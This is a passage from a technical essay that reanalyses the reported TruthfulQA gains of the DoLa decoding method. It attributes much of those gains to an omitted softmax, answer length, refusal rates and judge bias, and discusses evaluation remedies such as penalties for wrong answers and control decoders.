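| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 (+6.6) | 40.6 → 63.8 (+23.2) | 19.2 → 32.1 (+12.9) |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 (+0.6) | 43.3 → 64.9 (+21.6) | 20.8 → 34.8 (+14.0) |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 (−1.2) | 49.5 → 62.3 (+12.8) | 24.2 → 34.0 (+9.8) |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 (+0.3) | 46.9 → 64.6 (+17.7) | 22.7 → 34.3 (+11.6) |

MC2 and MC3 rise steeply at every size, but MC1 rises clearly only in the smallest model. Chuang and colleagues point out that MC1 fluctuates more because it gives each question either a full point or nothing. With 817 questions, a score near 30 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Noise could hide a small gain in one model, but it doesn't easily explain why MC1 changed by an average of −0.1 points across the three larger models while MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points.

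The MC2 scores with DoLa are also strangely similar across all four models, ranging from 62.3 to 64.9 percent, although the largest model has nine times as many parameters as the smallest and presumably stores many more facts. We would expect such similar scores if they depended mainly on the answer key and only slightly on the model.

### The missing softmax

DoLa's last step is a softmax over the log-ratios $F$. For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues left this step out and summed the values of $F$ directly. They disclosed in an appendix that the scores were higher without the softmax and that they omitted it for this task only. When Da Silva and colleagues recalculated the scores in 2025, they treated the omission as an error, because the evaluator should sum log-probabilities and the values of $F$ are not log-probabilities.

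The earlier example about the capital of Washington State shows the difference. "Seattle" had a log-ratio of 0 and "Olympia" one of 1.39. Read as a log-probability, 1.39 would mean that "Olympia" has a probability of 4. The softmax divides each ratio by the sum of the ratios, which is 5, and the log-probabilities come out at −1.61 and −0.22. In general,

$$\log \hat p(x) = F(x) - \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_w \frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}$$

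where the sum runs over the tokens that survive the cut-off. For a whole answer, the raw total is therefore

$$\sum_j F(a_j) = \log \hat p(a) + \sum_j \log Z_j$$

Leaving out the softmax adds one $\log Z$ for every token in the answer. When the cut-off bars no tokens, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$Z \geq \Big(\sum_w \sqrt{q_N(w)}\Big)^2 \geq 1$$

so $\log Z$ is never negative. The omission then works as a bonus that tends to grow with the length of the answer.

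With raw log-ratios, an extra token can raise an answer's total. Suppose that every token scores +0.5, whatever it says. An answer of eight tokens totals 4 and an answer of four tokens totals 2, so the longer one receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2} = 0.88$$

of the probability in the MC2 formula. If every token scores −0.5 instead, the totals are −4 and −2, and the longer answer receives only 0.12. The evaluator would record a large difference in truthfulness between two scoring rules that know nothing about either answer.

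The effect is stronger when answers differ more in length. If a question's only reference answers were Sun's false answer of 4 tokens and his true answers of 9, 11 and 13 tokens, adding 0.5 per token would give an MC2 of 99 percent and a perfect MC3, while subtracting 0.5 per token would give an MC2 of 11 percent and an MC3 of zero.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute DoLa's apparent advantage to log-ratios that were all positive, which favoured the longest answer. This is plausible for the tokens in the reference answers, although the log-ratios cannot be positive for every token in the vocabulary, because each layer's probabilities sum to one. The average of $F$ over the vocabulary, weighted by final-layer probability, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two layers, which is never negative. Tokens with high final-layer probability therefore tend to have positive log-ratios, and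 fluent reference answers consist mostly of such tokens.

An extreme case makes the bonus easier to see. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the early layer had no preference among them, each would have an early probability of 1/32,000, and the log-ratio would be

$$F(x) = \log q_N(x) + \log 32{,}000 \approx \log q_N(x) + 10.4$$

This is the ordinary log-probability plus a constant. A token with a final probability of 0.01 would add 5.8 to the answer's total instead of subtracting 4.6. Applying the softmax would cancel the constant, so DoLa would give the same scores as ordinary decoding.

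One of Chuang and colleagues' own variants fits this account well. It contrasts the final layer with layer 0, the word embeddings, which the network has not yet processed. Its MC2 scores were 61.7, 62.3, 61.1 and 63.6 percent for the four model sizes, only 1.0 to 2.6 points below the full method. DoLa's rationale calls for an early layer whose predictions are plausible but less factual than the final layer's. Layer 0 is a poor candidate for that, yet contrasting with it still produces most of the MC2 gain.

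Da Silva and colleagues tested the length explanation with a control decoder, meaning a decoder that reproduces a method's side effects without the information that is supposed to distinguish true answers. They took the final layer's logits, shifted them so that the lowest was zero, added 20 to each and summed the results without a softmax. Every token thus added at least 20 to an answer's total, and no earlier layer played any part. These are their results for LLaMA-7B, in percent:

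| Scoring rule | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-probabilities | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Logits plus a constant, no contrast, no softmax | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |

The control decoder comes within 0.3 points of unnormalised DoLa on all three scores. This match is a little less surprising because Da Silva and colleagues chose the constant, 20, because it raised the scores most. Similar totals can also come from different questions, and only a question-by-question comparison would show whether the two rules pick the same answers. Still, crediting the published MC2 gain to facts in the later layers requires explaining why a constant does about as well.

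The constant raised MC2 and MC3 in all ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tried. It raised MC1 in the seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and lowered it in the three with 70 or 72 billion. Chuang and colleagues' table similarly shows a clear MC1 gain only at 7 billion parameters. A length bonus may help a weak model more because the model makes fewer right choices that the bonus could overturn.

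However, raw log-ratios do not guarantee a gain. When Chuang and colleagues applied DoLa to GPT2-Medium, an older model with 335 million parameters, MC2 fell from 41.9 to 41.4 percent and MC3 from 20.0 to 16.4. They suggest that such a small model has too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ. The published scores also fit another explanation, that the log-ratios of its answer tokens were lower or more often negative, which would have weakened the bonus or turned it into a penalty.

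### What remains after normalisation

Restoring the softmax halves LLaMA-7B's gain on MC2, from 23.2 to 11.6 points, and reduces its gain on MC3 from 12.9 to 9.0. The gain on MC1 hardly changes. The normalised scores in Chuang and colleagues' appendix are 31.9, 52.2 and 28.2 percent for MC1, MC2 and MC3. Da Silva and colleagues independently obtained almost the same figures. They call the remaining improvement substantial, though it was close to zero for most of the other models they tested.

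The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An MC1 score of 31.8 percent corresponds to 260 correct questions out of 817, compared with 210 under ordinary scoring. A net gain of 50 would be more than two standard errors from zero even if the two sets of correct questions did not overlap, and further from zero with a more realistic overlap. However, Da Silva and colleagues chose the setting with the highest MC1 on these same questions, which somewhat inflates DoLa's score.

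Answer length could still affect the scores after normalisation. Each additional token again lowers an answer's total, so long answers no longer receive a bonus, but the contrast may change the size of that reduction. If each token lowers the total by less, DoLa weakens the usual preference for short answers, which can raise the TruthfulQA score. Dividing each total by the number of tokens, as FACTOR does, would show how much of the gain remains.

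### The floor under barred tokens

The floor of −1000 that Chuang and colleagues set for barred tokens also distorts the scores, and restoring the softmax does not correct this. Suppose that a true answer has four tokens that each score +2 and a fifth that the cut-off bars, so it totals −992. A false answer has five tokens that each score −1, so it totals −5. If $\log Z$ is 2 at every position, normalising subtracts 10 from both totals. The false answer still leads by 987 and gets nearly all of the probability in MC2, even though the true answer's other four tokens scored much higher.

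The floor works against long answers, because each token is another chance to fall below the threshold. If each token had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, an answer of 4 tokens would avoid the floor 81 percent of the time and an answer of 12 tokens only 54 percent. The floor may also work against true answers on this benchmark, because many of the false answers are familiar sayings with predictable wording, while a correction of the saying is more likely to contain a surprising word.

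Da Silva and colleagues tried six values of the cut-off $\alpha$. We can use their normalised results for LLaMA-7B to check whether the floor explains the remaining gain. The last column gives accuracy on the news set of FACTOR, for which they used a different group of candidate layers. All figures are percentages.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 | 58.5 |
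| 0 | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 58.8 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 19.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 25.6 | 49.7 | 19.0 | 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 50.7 | 17.5 | 57.8 |
| 0.75 | 23.9 | 55.3 | 18.0 | 58.2 |
| 0.9 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 18.5 | 55.5 |

The floor plays no part in the normalised MC2 of 52.0 percent, because that score comes from the run with $\alpha = 0$, where the decoder bars no tokens. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Chuang and colleagues state for their experiments, MC1 and MC3 are within 0.2 points of ordinary scoring, and MC2 is only 3.5 points above it.

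This makes the remaining gain harder to interpret as an improvement in decoding. A decoder needs the cut-off to keep out nonsense tokens when it generates text, but not when it scores multiple-choice answers that are already written. The TruthfulQA gain therefore comes from a version of DoLa that nobody would use to generate text.

There is also a discrepancy between the two papers. Chuang and colleagues' normalised scores of 31.9, 52.2 and 28.2 percent nearly match Da Silva and colleagues' results at $\alpha = 0$ and are far from those at $\alpha = 0.1$. The choice of candidate layers cannot explain this, since both groups used the upper half of the network. Perhaps the original multiple-choice runs had no cut-off despite the stated setting, but the published figures are not enough to tell. If so, the floor did not contribute to the original TruthfulQA gains either.

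The lower rows of the table show how MC2 can mislead. At $\alpha = 0.9$, MC2 reaches its highest value, 55.6 percent, while MC1 and MC3 are both lower than under ordinary scoring. Assuming that Da Silva and colleagues kept a floor of the same kind, a high cut-off bars many tokens and the answers' totals differ by thousands. MC2 is then close to either 1 or 0 on most questions, depending on whether the top answer is true. If a question has three true answers, ranking any of them first brings MC2 close to 1, but only the designated one counts for MC1. A rise in MC2 alone is therefore weak evidence of better ranking.

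The opposite setting works best on FACTOR, where the largest gain, about 4 points, appears at $\alpha = 0.1$ and almost disappears at $\alpha = 0$. None of the values tested gives LLaMA-7B a clear gain on both MC1 and FACTOR. Normalisation does not explain this, since Chuang and colleagues say they omitted the softmax only on TruthfulQA. The cut-off may be working as intended, protecting the contrast from unreliable ratios between tiny probabilities. Alternatively, the floor may alone produce the ranking. An edited word in one of FACTOR's false sentences is more likely to fall below the threshold, which lowers the sentence's score by 1,000 points, and that threshold depends only on the final layer's probabilities. Keeping the floor and scoring all other tokens by their ordinary log-probabilities would distinguish the two explanations.

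### When the model sees all the options

Calculating the score correctly does not help if the answer options reveal which one is right. One MC1 question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the single right answer. A third says that the song is secretly about drug use. The only option on a different subject is the loss of childhood innocence, which is the right answer.

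These tricks work on most of the benchmark. On a sample of 256 MC1 questions, random guessing would be right 22.4 percent of the time, while always choosing the odd one out would be right 73 percent of the time. A decision tree that also eliminates options implying one another could in theory reach 79.6 percent without using the question. That figure relies on hand labels and is probably a slight overestimate. A working version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the options with the question hidden, reached 66.6 percent. GPT-4 scored 60 percent on TruthfulQA at its release.

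The two-option version that *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* introduced in January 2025 leaves nothing to eliminate. Models score higher on it, but blind guessing is right half the time with two options, so the higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem that models made little use of test-taking tricks on the old version. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 69 percent on the old version and 80 percent on the new one. If test-taking tricks doubled its success on the guessed questions in the old version, from 22.4 to about 45 percent, it would score 78 percent there, still less than on the new version.

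The repaired TruthfulQA also has patterns in its answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no separate training set, they trained on a random half of the items and tested on the other half. The model picked correctly on 83 percent of the repaired TruthfulQA. This baseline indicates how much of a score a model could get from the options alone.

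Other benchmarks have the same problem. The same procedure gave 39 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images, the classifier scored 51 percent without the image or the question. Cleaning up a benchmark does not always help. The classifier scored 87 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and 93 percent on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of it.

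There are two reasons to interpret the 83 percent cautiously. First, a model that has not been trained on the options may not use the same cues. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training, but 23 percent when it was only prompted. Second, TruthfulQA's options can reveal the subject even when the question is hidden. One of the reference answers is that water cannot be turned into wine, which a model can recognise as true without seeing the question. Some of the 83 percent may therefore reflect factual knowledge, which is much less likely on benchmarks whose options are bare names or numbers.

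### When the model scores each answer separately

DoLa's multiple-choice scoring gives the model only one reference answer at a time. The model cannot compare two options and find that they are paraphrases, so the decision tree's 79.6 percent result is not direct evidence about DoLa's gains.

Cues within a single answer do carry over. The control decoder showed this for length. Other cues might include a negation, a hedge such as "there is no evidence", or phrasing that is more common in the true answers than in the false ones. The prompt may strengthen these cues. Da Silva and colleagues placed six example questions, each with a correct answer, before every test question, and a model can pick up the style of those answers without learning any facts from them. If the contrast gives more weight to that style, the scores rise even though recall stays the same.

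In HaluEval QA, the length of a single answer is a strong cue to whether it is false. A rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters as false is correct 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for GPT-3.5. Because long answers in this benchmark are usually false, a model that shifted towards favouring length could score higher on TruthfulQA and lower on HaluEval.

Paraphrases in the answer key also affect MC2, even though the model scores each answer separately. If a true answer and a false answer are equally probable, MC2 is 50 percent. If the key instead lists three wordings of the false answer, each as probable as the true one, MC2 falls to 25 percent without any change in the model.

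A related problem, called surface-form competition, arises because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same idea. Suppose that a model is asked what happens if you smash a mirror. It gives a probability of 0.30 to "seven years of bad luck" and a total of 0.60 to the idea that nothing in particular happens, spread evenly over six wordings. Each true wording has only 0.10, so the model gets the question wrong on MC1 even though it gives twice as much probability to the truth. TruthfulQA is probably prone to this problem, because popular falsehoods often have a fixed wording and corrections seldom do.

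One remedy is to subtract the score that each answer receives without the question:

$$s(a \mid \text{question}) - s(a \mid \text{neutral prompt}) = \log \frac{p(a \mid \text{question})}{p(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

The neutral prompt could be just the word "Answer:". In the mirror example, suppose that "seven years of bad luck" has a probability of 0.010 after the neutral prompt, because it is a stock phrase, and "nothing happens" has a probability of 0.001. If the question multiplies the first probability by 30 and the second by 100, the true answer, "nothing happens", ranks higher after the correction. The correction also removes part of the length effect, because length lowers an answer's probability under both prompts.

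This formula has the same form as contrastive decoding, with the score under the neutral prompt in place of the amateur model's score. The similarity suggests another way DoLa might raise multiple-choice scores. If early layers predict stock phrases well, subtracting their predictions would lower the scores of familiar wordings, true or false. On a benchmark whose false answers are often popular sayings, that would look like better recall. Subtracting the neutral-prompt score is therefore a useful comparison for DoLa, because it corrects for familiar wording without using any earlier layer.

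An answer-only baseline could test this more directly by replacing every TruthfulQA question with the neutral prompt and computing MC1 with and without the contrast. If LLaMA-7B still gained about 6 points, the gain could not depend on connecting a question to its answer. It could still reflect some knowledge, because many of the reference answers are complete statements. Short answers such as "Volvo" and "BMW" would make the result clearer, because they are true or false only as answers to a question, such as which company made the bus.

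## Refusals, length and judges in free-form answers

DoLa's main reported gain of 12 to 17 points is on the free-form version of TruthfulQA, where refusals, hedges and added detail can all change the score.

Lin and colleagues graded every answer for truth and for informativeness on scales from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. "I have no comment" scores 1.0 for truth because it asserts nothing. Its informativeness score is 0.1 if the question has an answer, but 1.0 if nobody could know the answer, such as who will win a future election. On most questions, a refusal therefore counts as truthful but uninformative and adds nothing to the truthful-and-informative rate.

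### How a penalty changes the number of refusals

The prompt has a large effect on refusals. TruthfulQA's default prompt contains six sample questions with answers, and the one about the square root of banana is answered "I have no comment". A "helpful" version adds instructions to avoid common myths and to give that same reply unless completely certain. With the largest GPT-3 model, the added instructions raised the truthful rate by 38 points, but the truthful-and-informative rate by only 3.

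Subtracting a second set of log-probabilities during decoding can add or remove refusals, whether or not the model can answer correctly. Suppose, as an invented example, that starting an answer with "I" leads to "I have no comment" and starting with "The" leads to an assertion. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.45 and "The" 0.40, so greedy decoding produces a refusal. If the subtracted values come from a smaller model that gives "I" 0.05 and "The" 0.50, the probability ratios are 9 and 0.8, and a refusal becomes almost certain. If they come from an early layer that gives "I" 0.45 and "The" 0.10, the ratios are 1 and 4, and decoding produces an assertion.

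Chuang and colleagues observed both effects. Refusals rose sharply when they used LLaMA-7B as the amateur for larger LLaMA models. They suspect that the larger models follow the prompt better than the 7B model does, so the subtraction favours the reply that the prompt suggests. DoLa reduced refusals at every size. Perhaps the probability of a phrase copied from the prompt is mostly settled by the middle layers, as it is for words copied from the question, and then grows too little in the later layers for DoLa to boost it much. The repetition penalty may also contribute, since it usually applies to tokens in the prompt as well, which include the words of the refusal but also many words that an ordinary answer needs.

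### Where DoLa's 12 to 17 points come from

The table gives the published results in percent. The last column is an estimate of how often the model was truthful when it answered.

| Model | Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both | Refused | Truthful when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Greedy | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 28.3 |
| | DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 | 0.6 | 41.8 |
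| LLaMA-13B | Greedy | 38.8 | 93.6 | 32.4 | 6.7 | 34.4 |
| | Two-model contrast | 55.3 | 80.2 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 43.9 |
| | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | Greedy | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 39.4 |
| | Two-model contrast | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 | 50.4 |
| | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | Greedy | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| | Two-model contrast | 75.0 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 54.9 |
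| | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 | 52.0 |

The truthful-and-informative rate is the truthful rate minus the share of answers that are truthful but uninformative. This lets us split each of DoLa's gains into two parts, in percentage points:

| Model | Total gain | Change in truthful rate | Fewer truthful but uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.9 | +11.7 | +2.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.2 | +10.0 | +2.2 |
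| LLaMA-33B | 17.4 | −6.1 | +23.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 14.4 | +4.1 | +10.3 |

The totals look consistent across sizes but come from different changes in behaviour. LLaMA-33B has the largest gain even though it made more false statements with DoLa than without. In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, greedy decoding gave no comment on the effects of red shoes, while DoLa answered that they make it harder to hide, which the judge model marked false. LLaMA-7B refused only 2.9 percent of questions without DoLa, so fewer refusals cannot explain its gain of nearly 14 points.

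The estimates in the last column of the first table assume that the judge counted every refusal as truthful. For LLaMA-33B under greedy decoding, this gives

$$\frac{62.5 - 38.1}{100 - 38.1} = 39.4\%$$

By this measure, DoLa improves all four models by 13 to 14 points, so even at 33B it probably did more than turn refusals into answers of the usual quality.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The refusal column counts only "I have no comment", so replies such as "I don't know" and empty truths such as "If you smash a mirror, you smash a mirror" are counted as answers. The judge also appears to have accepted some refusals as informative. LLaMA-33B refused 38.1 percent of questions under greedy decoding, but only 31.0 percent of its answers were judged uninformative, so refusals judged informative made up at least 7.1 percent of its answers. The rule for unanswerable questions may explain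 some of these, and judge errors may explain others. Counting these refusals as informative raises the greedy baseline's score. If we leave out all refusals, truthful assertions increase from 24.4 percent of questions under greedy decoding to 48.2 percent under the alternative method, a larger increase than the published 17.4 points.

DoLa also changed which questions the model answered. LLaMA-33B attempted 62 percent of questions without DoLa and 92 percent with it. If its original answers all stayed the same, about 80 percent of its answers to the newly attempted questions would have to be truthful to produce the new totals. That is twice the rate for its original answers, so the model would have to have refused mainly easy questions without DoLa. If only 39 percent of the new answers were truthful, the rate on the questions it already answered must have risen to about 59 percent. The published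 totals are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

Accounting for refusals also cannot separate better recall from a more sceptical tone. Asked how to contact the dead, LLaMA-33B recommended séances under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it said that there is no known scientific way. Many TruthfulQA questions presuppose a myth, so a general tendency to deny things would produce many such improvements. Other examples look more like better recall, such as when the model's date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence changed from 4 July to 2 August 1776. Lin and colleagues wrote control questions that could help to distinguish the two. They changed one to three words in a question about a myth to turn it into ordinary trivia, for instance by asking about the uses of mops instead of broomsticks. A decoder that only makes the model more sceptical should not improve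 its answers to these questions, and might make them worse.

Wu and colleagues found a similar mixture in instruction-tuned models. On Llama-2-7B-chat, DoLa raised the truthful-and-informative rate by 9.6 points. A higher truthful rate accounted for 3.6 of those points, and a drop in answers that were truthful but uninformative accounted for the rest. Their own method, END, raised the combined rate of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct from 40.8 to 62.1 percent, while the truthful rate fell from 73.6 to 70.8 percent. Refusals fell from 34.2 to 8.6 percent, so the whole gain on this model came from answering more often.

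### An inconsistency in the contrastive-decoding scores

In the rows for the two-model contrast, the "both" column equals the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate. For LLaMA-33B, 81.5 percent of 45.0 percent is 36.7 percent, which matches the published figure. This pattern holds in no other row. For greedy decoding on the same model, the multiplication gives 43.1 percent, but the published figure is 31.7 percent.

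When a method refuses often, multiplying its truthfulness rate by its informativeness rate gives the wrong share of answers that are both, because refusals count as truthful but uninformative. If a model refused half the questions and answered the rest falsely, both rates would be 50 percent and their product 25 percent, but no answer would be both truthful and informative. Lin and colleagues therefore judge truth and informativeness together for each answer before averaging.

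The multiplied figure could match the real share by coincidence, but that is unlikely for three models in a row. A coincidence at 33B would also mean that more than half of the false answers were uninformative, compared with fewer than one in 50 in every greedy and DoLa row. Chuang and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated the contrastive-decoding rows differently from the others.

If almost no answers were both false and uninformative, the correct percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative is close to the truthful rate plus the informative rate minus 100. For the two-model contrast, this gives about 35.5, 26.5 and 32.9 percent at 13B, 33B and 65B, against the published 44.4, 36.7 and 43.4. The method would then score below greedy decoding at 33B, and probably slightly below it at 65B, instead of above it at both sizes. DoLa's gains over greedy decoding would not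 change, and its lead over the two-model contrast would be larger than the table shows. If we instead multiplied the two rates in every row, DoLa's gains over greedy decoding would shrink to between 9 and 12 points.

### When more refusals are an improvement

Even when the combined score is low, refusing more is an improvement if the model mostly withholds answers that would have been wrong. On LLaMA-65B, greedy decoding gave truthful answers to about 31.1 percent of questions and false answers to 49.8 percent. The two-model contrast roughly halved the share of false answers, to 25.0 percent, and lowered the share of truthful ones slightly, to 30.4 percent.

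At 33B, the same method reduced truthful answers by 5.6 points and false ones by 19.0. Refusing the same number of answered questions at random would have reduced them by 9.7 and 14.9 points. The observed changes are net, since some answers may also have switched between true and false. The results suggest that the contrast helped the models avoid questions they would get wrong, though it did not help them state more facts. A fair baseline would be greedy decoding that refuses equally often, on the questions where the model assigns its own answer the lowest probability.

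Many benchmarks do not reward this kind of caution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of success beats a refusal. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a stated confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

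$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a deduction of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

This rule changes which decoding method ranks first for LLaMA-33B. The table shows total points per 100 questions, with zero points for refusals and the same estimates of truthful and false answers as before.

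| Deduction for a false answer | Greedy | Two-model contrast | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 48.2 |
| 1 | −13.1 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | −88.1 | −36.7 | −82.6 |
| 9 | −313.1 | −147.7 | −344.2 |

DoLa scores highest when the deduction for an error is small. The two-model contrast overtakes it at about 1.2 points, and greedy decoding at about 3.9. For a user who considers a falsehood four times as bad as a correct answer is good, DoLa made this model slightly worse. At the two highest deductions, refusing every question would beat all three methods. However, nobody told these models how many points an error would lose. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the prompt, because without it no single balance between answering and refusing is best for every purpose.

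Newer benchmarks account for refusals in several ways. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports an index from −100 to 100 that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong answers and counts refusals as zero. Its prompt, as quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) uses a reliability score that gives more weight to errors when a model answers often and to correct answers when it often abstains.

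*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of OpenAI's SimpleQA test of short factual questions, reports accuracy, the share of questions attempted and accuracy among those attempted. It also gives an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted,

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* show how these measures differ. o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly and 75 percent wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly. o4-mini is therefore two points ahead on accuracy, but it is behind on F1, at 24 percent to 30, and when each error deducts one point, at −51 to −4. F1 still encourages some guessing. Under its formula, another attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of success exceeds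 half the current F1. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is only 15 percent.

Refusal rates also complicate comparisons between model families. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, the responses of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the description of the subject 38.8 percent of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0 percent of questions and Gemma on 58.7 percent, which leaves abstention rates of about 31 and 3 percent. A decoding method that only discouraged refusals could therefore change Llama's results a lot and Gemma's hardly at all, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that Llama had more hidden knowledge.

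### Longer answers

Penalties can also change how much a model writes. On TruthfulQA, a more detailed answer tends to be more informative but has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, a one-claim answer is entirely true 90 percent of the time and a five-claim answer only 59 percent. Lin and colleagues' human graders gave a truth score of only 0.1 to an answer that mixed true and false claims, so long answers should often score lower under careful grading.

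Graders can easily miss errors in the details. Wu and colleagues compare three replies to a question about what Nixon meant by "I am not a crook". The reply from greedy decoding mentioned Watergate but gave no date, the one from END dated the remark to November 1973, and the one from DoLa dated it to 1977. Wu and colleagues present all three as correct, although the two dates cannot both be right. Another of their examples asks what happens to a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River. Greedy decoding produced a refusal, while END produced the answer that a drop in water pressure would probably kill the fish. Wu and colleagues call that answer reasonable and truthful, but counting it as improved recall seems doubtful.

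They also suggest that added names and dates can lead the model to a better answer, much as *Thinking to Recall* found for written-out reasoning. A prompt that asked for more detail might have the same effect without a penalty, so a fair comparison would use greedy answers of similar length.

Claim-by-claim scores such as FACTSCORE can favor shorter answers. Suppose one biography makes 10 claims, 8 of them true, and another makes 30, 18 of them true. The first scores 80 percent and the second 60 percent, although the second contains 10 more true claims (and 10 more false ones). A decoder could therefore raise its score by stopping before it reaches the obscure details. When a model refuses to write a biography, there are no claims to score, so the average also depends on whether the evaluator leaves the refusal out or gives it zero.

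One remedy is to decide how many true facts, $K$, a reader would want, and to combine the share of claims that are true with progress towards that number:

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $S$ is the number of true claims and $N$ the number of all claims. With $K = 20$, the short biography scores 53 percent and the long one 72 percent. With $K = 8$ the order reverses, with scores of 89 and 75 percent. No value of $K$ is right for every reader, so publishing the numbers of true and false claims alongside the combined score is more informative. For example, DESCAPE's 20-point gain on Llama's biographies would be stronger evidence if the number of true claims had also held steady or risen.

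### Changing the judge

Lin and colleagues trained their judge model on about 22,400 labelled answers, some of them reference answers and the rest from models available in 2021. The judge is most reliable on answers that resemble these. For the largest GPT-3 model, it agreed with people on 96.2 percent of answers with the default prompt and 79.8 percent with a "long-form" prompt, which presents the answer as part of a blog post.

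On balance, the disagreements favored the long-form answers. People rated 20.4 percent of the default answers and 35.7 percent of the long-form answers truthful, while the judge rated 20.6 and 40.5 percent truthful. Relying on the judge would have overstated the gain from the long-form prompt by 4.6 points. Even with human grading, changing the prompt raised the share of answers rated both truthful and informative from 18.2 to 24.0 percent.

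A companion model that grades informativeness agreed with people on 86.2 percent of the long-form answers, slightly below the 87.0 percent that calling every answer informative would have achieved. Lin and colleagues report that the model has a strong bias towards labelling long answers informative, which could inflate the score of any decoding method that lengthens replies.

Changing the judge can move scores in the same way. If a share $t$ of answers is truthful, and the judge accepts a share $u$ of truthful answers and a share $v$ of false ones, it will report

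$$tu + (1-t)v$$

Suppose 40 percent of answers are truthful and the judge accepts 95 percent of these. If it also accepts 10 percent of the false answers, it reports a truthful rate of 44 percent. A judge that instead accepts 20 percent of the false answers reports 50 percent for the same text. Using one judge for both decoding methods removes this difference only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both sets of answers, which is doubtful when one method's answers are much longer.

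Wu and colleagues note that the original judge can no longer be recreated because OpenAI stopped supporting further training of Curie, the GPT-3 model they would have needed, in 2024. They trained a new judge from davinci-002 and used it to grade every method in their main comparison. This makes comparisons within their table fairer, but doesn't help when comparing their scores with the DoLa scores from 2023. They describe the new judge as more precise, but report no check against human labels.

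Some newer benchmarks specify the grader more closely. SimpleQA Verified names a dated version of GPT-4.1. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its only judge for questions of this kind and averages three gradings of each response, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias. Companies can withdraw these models too, but if researchers publish the answers, others can regrade both decoding methods with a new judge and ask people to check a sample, especially of long answers and those that replaced a refusal.

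## Experiments that remove the contrast and keep its side effects

Published totals can suggest how much of a gain came from fewer refusals or longer answers, but an experiment can test this directly, for example by running a control decoder. Da Silva and colleagues used one that added a constant to LLaMA-7B's logits. If the control scores as well as the full method, we can explain the gain without the method's stated mechanism. The mechanism could still contribute, because two decoders can reach the same total by getting different questions right. If the full method scores higher, the difference may come from the mechanism or from a side effect that the control failed to copy.

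The most detailed experiments of this kind use models that answer questions about images. The results show how a contrast and a cut-off behave separately. But these models' errors concern what is in a picture, not facts stored during training, so the results are not evidence about whether DoLa helps a text model recall facts.

### Answering "yes" more often

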